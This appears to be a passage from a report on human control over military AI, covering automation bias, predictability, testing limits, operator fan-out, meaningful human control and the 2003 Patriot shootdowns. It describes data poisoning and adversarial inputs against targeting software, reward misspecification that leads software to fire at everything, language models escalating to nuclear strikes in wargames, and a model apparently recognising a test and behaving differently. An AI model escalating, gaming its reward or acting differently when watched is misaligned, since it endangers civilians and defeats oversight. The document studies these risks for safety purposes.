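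Talbert saw a version of this while playing on the enemy side in a training exercise. Software was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras when a man from the opposing team slipped out by a side exit, lightly disguised and with his head lowered. He did not match what the software had been trained to detect, so it ranked that camera's footage below the others. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage by hand and recognising his uneven walk, after another sensor suggested that he had left.

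Talbert draws too sharp a line between the new problem and automation bias. An analyst who could have watched the side exit but looked only at the footage the software prioritised has made an omission error. The new problem arises when the analyst can't access the discarded material, or when nobody knows it exists. In the base-rate example, the reviewer never sees the five real targets the software missed, however carefully they check the 194 flags.

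The battery could have a milder form of this problem. If the software shows a track, an interceptor and a launch button, it leaves out the option of waiting. The commander may know that waiting is possible, but has to think of it unprompted during a raid.

Filtering is unavoidable because nobody can examine 10,000 objects one by one. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to state when software must display rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows decisions. He accepts that the delay may be impractical in missile defence, where seconds matter, and would apply these requirements mainly to planned strikes. He also proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has made an initial judgment. This could reduce over-reliance on the targets the software shows, but he recognises that it would not restore any the software had left out.

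Talbert draws on his own experience and published accounts of exercises and operations, which show that the problem can occur but not how often. To measure that, researchers could give some officers a single recommended target and others the same target alongside two that the software had ranked lower, with "do not strike" listed as an option. They would compare how often each group struck the wrong target, or struck when it should have waited.

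Software can also distort a decision by adding options. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and forces have always left many alone, sometimes because they lacked the staff to find them. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year and software identifies 50 in a day. He argues that finding targets this much faster could greatly increase destruction even if every target is lawful. The argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether forces in a bitter urban war would hold back without the software. Still, even perfectly calibrated reviewers would not remove the danger he describes, because they would be right to accept each target as lawful and might never be asked whether to attack so many.

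## Why machine behaviour is hard to predict

To know when to follow its software and when to overrule it, a crew has to predict, at least roughly, where the software will go wrong. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, point out that a system's correct results, like its mistakes, can be unpredictable. If an air-defence battery launches at a track that its commander took for a returning jet, the launch will surprise the commander even if the track was a missile. The commander may then switch the software off and fail to stop the next missile.

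### What predictability depends on

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, which Holland Michel wrote for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that predictability depends on the machine, its surroundings and how well the user can understand the system (summarised in Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). For the battery, this raises three separate questions.

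| Kind of predictability | Question | In the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Does the machine perform as it did in tests? | The software makes errors about as often as it did in the trials |
| Operational | Can people foresee what it will do on this mission? | That depends on which tracks arrive, and nobody knows this in advance |
| The operator's own | Can this person foresee it, with this training and this much time? | An engineer who knows that the stored return corridor is out of date expects wrong labels; a commander who doesn't know is surprised |

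A machine can be technically predictable and still surprise the people who launch it. Suppose an anti-radar drone has hit a transmitting radar in every trial, and a crew sends it into an area with five radars, one of them beside a clinic. The crew knows that the drone will hit a radar, but not which one or when. The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable in this way, since their users do not choose the specific target, time or place.

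The drone follows a simple rule, so its makers can at least explain how it will react to any signal. The ICRC calls this predictability in the narrow sense, meaning knowledge of the process, and warns that machine learning reduces that too. A force can recover some predictability by limiting the mission. If the crew restricts the drone to ten minutes over a valley with a single radar, the crew can name the target. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), Paul Scharre similarly wrote that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea.

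### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy tricks

UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) separates safety risks, which come from a technology's own weaknesses, from security risks, which come from deliberate attacks. Either can produce the same wrong label on the battery's screen.

The most common safety problem is that a military uses a machine in conditions that differ from those in which it learned its task. ARI, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained to read overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Its answers would still appear confident, so an analyst would get no warning that they were unreliable.

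ARI contrasts such models with older systems like Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, whose if-then rules engineers can trace. Being able to trace the rules helps more after an accident than before one. Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003 even though its rules were traceable, and *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their programmers did not foresee.

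An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified the apple as an iPod. In the article's hypothetical military example, a robot clearing explosives from a street passes over a bomb labelled "soccer ball". That trick may not work on newer programs, but an enemy can keep trying others until one does.

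Horowitz and colleagues describe two more technical attacks. The first feeds a trained network carefully altered data that it misidentifies with high confidence. The second, data poisoning, corrupts the examples the network learns from. Poisoning is harder to notice in the field because the attack is over before the crew receives the software. If someone had slipped mislabelled tracks into the battery's training data, the software could work perfectly until a missile flew the one profile that the attacker had trained it to classify as friendly.

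### Updates and badly stated goals

Software updates can also surprise a force's own operators. Suppose the battery's supplier trains the software on new data so that it recognises small drones better. The new version finds more drones, but it is also more likely than the old one to label a slow, damaged jet as hostile. A crew that has used the old version for six months now has the wrong expectations about how the software will classify such a jet, and is more confident in them because of its experience.

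*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons may adapt to complex surroundings and develop strategies that were never part of their programming. This is a serious concern for a weapon that continues to learn in service, because its behaviour could change without a formal update. If the supplier freezes the software before delivery, the weapon cannot learn in the field, but it may already have learned an odd strategy in training that testing did not reveal.

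Such strategies often come from a goal that leaves something out. In 2023 a story spread that a simulated US Air Force drone had attacked its own operator. War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that by virtually all accounts the simulation never took place, but argues that dangerous and unexpected behaviour is a real part of testing new weapons.

This could happen with the battery without any exotic technology. If developers score its software only on the missiles it stops, the best strategy is to fire at everything, including the jets. If they add a penalty for hitting jets but none for using up interceptors, the software may fire three interceptors at every doubtful track and have none left for the second wave. In both cases the software does what the developers rewarded. They would have to notice the missing penalty themselves, and a trial with only one wave of missiles would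 not reveal the shortage of interceptors.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Two machines can each behave as their designers intended and still produce a result that neither designer expected. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within a system or between systems can create feedback loops. They consider these more likely when the systems rely on machine learning.

Allied systems can form such a loop. Suppose a friendly drone has self-protection software that makes it dive and turn whenever a fire-control radar locks on to it. The battery's software cannot confidently classify the drone, so it locks on to get better data. The drone then dives, which makes it look more like a missile, so the battery's software raises its estimate that the track is hostile and keeps the lock, and the drone keeps diving. Testing each system alone would reveal no fault.

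Opponents will not test their systems together, as allies can. For example, two navies might have uncrewed boats in the same strait. One navy's software keeps 20% more boats there than it counts on the other side, while the other's matches the number it counts. If each starts with ten boats, the first increases its total to 12, the second matches it, the first goes to 14 or 15, and after ten rounds each side has about 62. At five minutes a round, this takes less than an hour. Either navy could have predicted the outcome with simple arithmetic if it had known the other's rule.

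Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, where a state does something it did not intend, perhaps because of a malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses an opponent's red line. The build-up in the strait does not fit either definition neatly. Nothing malfunctioned, and although each admiral approved a rule, neither decided to send 62 boats. Horowitz and colleagues think the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. In the strait, it would give either admiral less time to notice the pattern and stop it.

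Adding safeguards does not always help. Spazian and colleagues note that backup measures can make a system more complex, which creates more places for hidden interactions.

### What clean trials can establish

Tests are good at exposing an unreliable system but much less efficient at showing that a system is reliable. If software fails one time in ten, 30 independent trials will reveal at least one failure about 96% of the time.

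If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about once in twenty attempts. One failure in 300 trials raises that 1% bound to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials, which would take more than eight years at ten a day.

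The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the way a force will use the system. Suppose the battery's software correctly labels 300 returning jets, of which only 12 have damaged transponders. For those 12 alone, the bound on the error rate is about 22%. If half the jets return with damaged transponders after heavy fighting, the software could mislabel about one jet in nine without contradicting the trials. If all 300 trials took place on one dry afternoon, they would not reveal a fault that appears only in rain.

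Simulators make it practical to run 30,000 trials, but the resulting bound applies only to performance in simulation. If the simulator's programmers never thought to include a jet trailing smoke, the software will not encounter one until it is used in war.

For many machines, engineers can use theory to predict what happens between the conditions they tested. If a bridge holds at ten tonnes and at twenty, it will hold at fifteen. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) explains that this reasoning fails for modern neural networks because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and there is usually no formal theory that guarantees what happens between two tested points. Nobody can run a large conventional program through every possible input either, although the framework contrasts neural networks with conventional software that testers can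 check exhaustively. But engineers can read a conventional program's code and reason about the cases they did not run.

The bound does not hold against an enemy who adapts. Suppose the battery mislabels missiles on one in 10,000 of the flight paths they could take. Trials on randomly chosen paths would probably give excellent results, but an enemy who discovers one of the bad paths will send every missile along it, and the failure rate will be close to 100%. A software update also weakens the bound, because the earlier trials tested a different version. The count of trials has to restart from zero for any behaviour the update may have changed.

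UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's 2021 report *Known Unknowns* describes the failures that remain as inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A commander who has read the trial results knows that the software will sometimes fail, but not when or how. Spazian and colleagues write that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically foresee, yet knowing that all such systems fail may itself be a reason to expect harm.

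### Language models

Large language models are also hard to predict because they usually draw each piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a planning assistant recommends striking first in 2% of runs. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if 50 headquarters each ask once, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

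A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. An officer who asks how to respond to "this attack" has already told the model that it was an attack. Three hundred runs of one prompt without a failure therefore bound the likely failure rate for that prompt only, and a slightly different description of the same crisis needs new runs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that these models invent facts and find patterns where none exist, particularly in long exchanges and unfamiliar conditions. It also holds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

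Researchers have used wargames for such evaluations, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are now well out of date. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. They found that models from different companies had distinct and consistent styles of play.

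Payne's 2026 study put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident.

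Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did, which changed the results sharply. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of all games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

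GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Applying the 3/n rule to those 18 turns would have put the chance of such a strike at no more than about 17% a turn, but the rule failed because the last turn before the deadline was unlike the others.

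Payne sensibly concludes that evaluators should test models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of a deadline. As Payne acknowledges, some scenarios had deadlines and others did not, so the stakes and the story changed too. GPT-5.2 also played only four no-deadline games against other models. Running one scenario 50 times with a deadline and 50 times without would be a much better test of the deadline's effect.

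All three companies have since released newer models. Payne saw striking parallels between these models' styles and those of the earlier generation in the 2025 tournaments, so some tendencies may persist from one generation to the next. A headquarters could use an older model's behaviour as a first guess about its successor's, but would still need to test the new model.

Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned forcing a halt "before Turn 20", although a real crisis would not have numbered turns. This does not show whether the model would have been more or less restrained with real missiles. But if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test than when it looks like work, more trials with test-like prompts will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

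### Asking for a forecast

Most of these tests measure the machine. To find out whether an operator can predict it, a researcher can stop a simulation just before the machine acts, ask the operator what it will do and how sure they are, and compare the answer with what the machine does. Armed forces have no agreed way to score these predictions. *The Black Box, Unlocked* called for standard metrics of predictability, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*.

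Payne's results suggest that it is useful to measure both the average size of forecasting errors and their direction. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its rivals missed by 97 points on average, with a bias of 43 points towards expecting too little aggression. Claude's missed by 85 points on average, but its bias was only 6 points because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. An instructor could tell an operator who made errors like GPT-5.2's to expect more aggression, but scattered errors like Claude's are harder to correct. Payne's forecasters were language models, so these figures do not measure how well officers would forecast.

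The Brier score is a common measure of how well someone predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose an operator must say how likely each of the battery's labels is to be right. In a test of 100 tracks, the software labels all 90 ordinary ones correctly but only five of ten damaged jets. An operator who answers 95% every time scores 0.048, which looks excellent, but knows only the software's average accuracy and not which tracks it is likely to mislabel. An operator who answers 99% for ordinary tracks and 50% for damaged jets scores 0.025.

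The test therefore needs enough difficult cases to tell the two operators apart, and a comparison with somebody who knows only the average. It should also include some crews who make no forecasts, because forecasting may make people watch the machine more closely than they would in service.

A poor score could be the fault of the operators or of the machine. The researcher can find out which by giving the same test to the engineers who built the software. If the engineers do much better than the operators, training should help. If they do no better, the force will have to change the software or restrict where it is used.

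## Whether a person can intervene in time

An operator at an air-defence battery may correctly predict that its software will label a damaged jet as a missile and still be unable to stop the launch. To control a launch, the battery's commander needs five things at once.

| Condition | What the commander needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about the track apart from the software's label | The screen shows the word "missile" and nothing else |
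| Time | Enough seconds to use the evidence | The interceptor leaves while the commander is still checking |
| Authority | Permission to overrule the software | Only headquarters may cancel a launch |
| A working means of intervention | A control that actually stops the launch | The cancel order travels over a jammed link |
| An alternative | Something else worth doing | The screen offers a choice of interceptors but no option to wait |

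*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reduces intervention to the ability to recognise that something needs doing and enough influence over events to do it. It warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) adds that the person must have self-control, which somebody having a seizure lacks, and fitting intentions, which an operator who won't make the effort lacks.

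People can easily overlook the need for an alternative, because a person who approves the only option offered still appears to be deciding. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched over a simulated delivery drone during ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and software made six, four, two or only one of them selectable. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Participants with only one selectable response felt less responsible for that crash than those with more, but having two, four or six made no difference. Participants rejected every response in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

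The study measured how responsible people felt, not how much control they had, and the participants were not trained operators. In the first nine emergencies, the software always left the correct response available, but people did better only when it left no other option, so keeping a real choice meant losing some accuracy. That loss is worth accepting if the software sometimes removes the right answer and people can tell, but the experiment did not test this.

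### The time budget

Whether the commander has enough time is a matter of subtraction:

Time to spare = time available − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a ridge hides low-flying objects from the battery's radar until they are 15 kilometres away instead of 30, which leaves the crew 40 seconds instead of 100. The battery is on its veto setting, so after 40 seconds it fires at anything it has labelled a missile. The commander needs 8 seconds to notice that a label looks wrong, 15 to work out that the track is a damaged jet, 7 to decide and 5 to cancel the launch. This takes 35 seconds in total, leaving 5 to spare.

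If two damaged jets clear the ridge together, a commander who deals with them in turn needs 70 seconds. The commander decides about the second jet 30 seconds after the interceptor has left, which is too late for a veto to work, even though the commander has the same button and authority for both jets.

Adding people may not help enough if one commander must still make every decision. Suppose two operators each examine one jet and report to the commander, who then decides and acts on each in turn. The reports arrive after 23 seconds, and the commander cancels the first launch at 35 seconds and the second at 47, seven seconds too late. If each operator could cancel a launch without asking the commander, both jets would survive. A single button that cancels every launch would also save both jets, but it would leave the base undefended if the next track were a missile.

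The commander also won't always have five seconds to spare, because 35 seconds is an average. If the commander's times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, about one decision in six will take longer than 40 seconds, even with a single track. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) warns that a person who is given a decision without the time or awareness to make it becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

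### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is roughly how long a person then needs to put it right.

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

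Suppose a patrol drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's time. While it flies, the operator can attend to three other drones for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4.

That figure is an upper limit, because an operator with four such drones is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy 75% of the time, and two would keep them busy 50% of the time.

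The estimate also assumes that the drones need help one after another. If each of the four needs help a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. In war, these moments are often related. For example, a single jammer can disturb all four drones at once, and the last one then waits 60 seconds for the operator.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

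Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone that needs help may wait because the operator is helping another drone or has not noticed. In the example, an average wait of 10 seconds lowers the fan-out from four to three, and one of 40 seconds lowers it to two.

An experiment tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had apparently lost track of them. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the large difference between the two waits is more informative than their length in seconds. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's support software.

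Even the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, lowered the estimate by 36%. If two 30-second periods began together and each check took 20 seconds, the operator would finish the second check ten seconds after the second drone had fired. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. It backfired because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected drones that needed them.

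Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. Cummings and Mitchell also recorded a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was taking no action, even though the operator might have been silently thinking about the problem.

The number of robots a person can supervise also depends on how long the person believes each robot can be left alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this belief from how long the robot can actually manage alone. It finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can supervise, and that the overestimate grows as the belief becomes less accurate. An operator who doesn't trust the patrol drone and checks it every 30 seconds would have time for two drones instead of four.

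*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* appears to contradict this, reporting that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out suggests. But its results come from mathematics and from simulations of robots surveying an area, where a robot that has to wait just covers its ground later. A commander who vetoes late cannot make up the lost time.

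### When the link fails

Olsen and Goodrich compare a slow communications link to neglect, since in both cases the machine has to operate without a person. Even a short delay can use up the time left to intervene. Suppose the battery's commander works from a distant headquarters, sees the radar picture three seconds late and sends a cancel order that takes three seconds to arrive. The total delay is six seconds and the commander had only five to spare, so the order arrives one second too late and the battery fires at the jet.

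If the link fails completely, the commander cannot intervene. Lost links, high speed and large numbers are also the main reasons forces automate, so forces will be most tempted to rely on autonomy when a human veto is least dependable.

When people can't intervene in time, they can still exercise control beforehand, which Van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. It gives people time to think, but they have to guess at the circumstances. With real-time control, exercised when the problem arises, they can see the circumstances but may have no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. One decision to make in advance is what a machine should do when it loses contact. A surveillance drone can fly home, but a battery has no harmless default, because holding fire may let a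 missile through and continuing to fire may kill a pilot.

### Measuring the person's share

A person can meet the deadline every time and still have almost no effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this with information theory. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. For an event with probability *p* that either happens or does not:

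H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when the two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For a weapon, let Z be the final action (fire or hold) and Y the software's classification of the target. The human share is

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the classification is known, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The ratio is 0 if the classification is enough to predict the action with certainty, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the action at all.

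Suppose the battery's software labels half of all tracks as missiles, and the commander approves 99% of the launches it recommends and never fires at anything else. Once the label is known, the uncertainty about whether the battery will fire is 0.081 bits for tracks labelled as missiles and zero for the others, an average of 0.040 bits. The battery fires at 49.5% of all tracks, so the uncertainty before the label is known is almost exactly 1 bit. The commander therefore accounts for about 4% of the total uncertainty, even though every launch requires the commander's approval.

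| Share of recommended launches the commander approves | Human share in the outcome |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |

Douer and Meyer also calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%, because it usually made sense to follow the machine. The share rose again if the operator and the designers disagreed about how bad each type of error was. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. In their view, people have a significant share only when they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information. The battery operator's radio call to the pilot would be one such source.

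The ratio is a good way to detect empty approvals, but a bad target because it doesn't measure whether the commander's decisions are right. A commander who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would score 100%. A commander who studied every track carefully and found the software wrong once in a hundred times would score 4%, the same as one who rejected launches at random at that rate, even though each of the careful commander's rejections might save a pilot.

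Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model also leaves out time and assumes stable conditions. It can therefore give the same score to a commander who must approve each launch and one who can only veto it. The difference would be large in the case of the two jets behind the ridge. The commander decides about the second jet too late to affect the launch, so the true human share in that shot is zero.

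### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 when calling for limits on autonomous weapons, but the group said little about what such control would require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the best-known philosophical answer. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They argue that a system under meaningful human control must satisfy two conditions, tracking and tracing.

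Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The battery would have the same fault if its software labelled everything in the return corridor a friend, because the labels would be correct only as long as no missile flew down the corridor.

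Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Suppose the battery's engineers know that the labels fail on jets with damaged transponders, but assume that any mistake will be the crew's responsibility. The commander accepts the responsibility but believes the labels are reliable. Neither the engineers nor the commander meet the condition, so the battery is outside meaningful human control. According to *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), such accounts aim to prevent "responsibility gaps", in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

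Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and a person may exercise control from far away or long before the attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that commanders keep control simply by following existing targeting procedures. A procedure can require a general to judge how the software will behave in a particular place, and whether an enemy could tamper with it, even if the general is unable to do so.

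### Control through limits set in advance

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. A thermostat's owner controls it even though it does not respond to the owner's moral reasons. If the owner forgets to turn up the heating for a visiting colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous, the owner has failed morally but still controls the thermostat. Similarly, somebody who fires a gun blindly into the air cannot control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. Wood adds that international law does not require any weapon to respond to reasons.

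Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good reply to the thermostat example. Their condition applies to the whole arrangement of people, devices and procedures, and a thermostat with an attentive owner does respond to the visitor's illness. They also accept that a system can be under control while serving bad reasons. They count an indiscriminate weapon as controlled, and the commander as guilty, when the commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. But Wood's criticism does expose a tension in their paper. Elsewhere they argue that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning the law of war requires, which sounds like a demand on the device alone.

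Whether the shooter in the gun example has control depends on what one wants control for. The shooter chose to fire and is plainly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. But once the bullets are in the air, nobody can protect the people below. The commander who chose the veto setting may also be responsible for the second pilot's death, even though no one could have stopped that launch in time. An account of control that only identifies who is responsible leaves out whether anyone could have prevented the death, which matters most to the pilot.

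Wood also objects to the demand that people control every individual attack, which he attributes to Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. He calls this a "ban in disguise" because it would rule out any weapon that works without supervision, including missile defences already in service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not make that demand, so on this point they are closer to Wood than the dispute suggests.

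Wood proposes instead that people control the weapon by setting limits before it is used. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people write the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises heavy vehicles by radar, sound and vibration but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. Wood would require users to know the weapon well enough to predict roughly what it will do, and he would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field.

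This is a strong argument against treating supervision as the only form of control, but the limits are only as reliable as the information used to set them. If a farmer harvests at night because rain is coming, the weapon cannot detect that the assumption of an empty field was wrong. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) also count authority over a system's design as meaningful involvement, but they point out that moving judgment to the design stage means no one deliberates at the moment of action.

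Wood also argues that autonomous weapons can extend a person's will, because whoever deploys one has to think through the targets, the place and the bystanders beforehand, but that decision support systems often lead people to hand their will over, partly through automation bias. This useful contrast depends more on how people behave than on the type of machine. A hurried commander can accept an autonomous weapon's default settings without thinking, and an analyst can form a view before looking at the software's output. Wood assumes competent users acting in good faith, and grants that design and training can improve decision support.

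Limits set in advance could give the battery's commander more control than the veto did. Suppose the commander confirms that every friendly jet is on the ground and then lets the software fire freely for ten minutes. Nobody needs to check individual tracks for returning jets, because there are none to hit. But if headquarters diverts a damaged jet to the base in the sixth minute, the commander has to hear about it and switch off automatic fire before the jet clears the ridge.

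## What operational failures show

US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Both times, the Patriot system reported a missile that did not exist. The commander of the invented battery has to catch the same error.

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it ranks the targets, and a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on early studies that found the software too brittle for those conditions. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic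 mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle every step. In Hawley's view, the apparent success led the Army to trust the system far too much.

### A minute to judge a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard instantly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. A transponder query got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

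The descending jet met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had made the criteria very broad to cover the many such missiles in the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The jet's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft that cannot identify themselves.

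The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. It also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training, communications or codes. US Central Command's investigation also found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", but its officials traced the misidentification to the jet's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two explanations can both be true, because a transponder reply would have prevented the launch and tighter criteria might have done so too.

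Public accounts do not establish which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the crew deciding to launch, which is consistent with the semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a person confirmed the mistaken engagement in some of the 2003 incidents, but they do not specify which ones. The mode may have mattered less than the crews' training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

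The crew understood what the symbol meant but not how loosely the software applied it. The Army could have predicted the error. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but that this information was never included in operators' training. The crew's control was mostly formal. They had the authority to hold fire and a minute to do so, but almost no evidence to check the label against.

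The crew's one alternative was to wait. The inquiry found that the software would then probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The accident had eight contributory factors, so we cannot tell from this one case how much difference any of them made, or whether a crew trained to be more sceptical would have held fire.

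### An order to get ready

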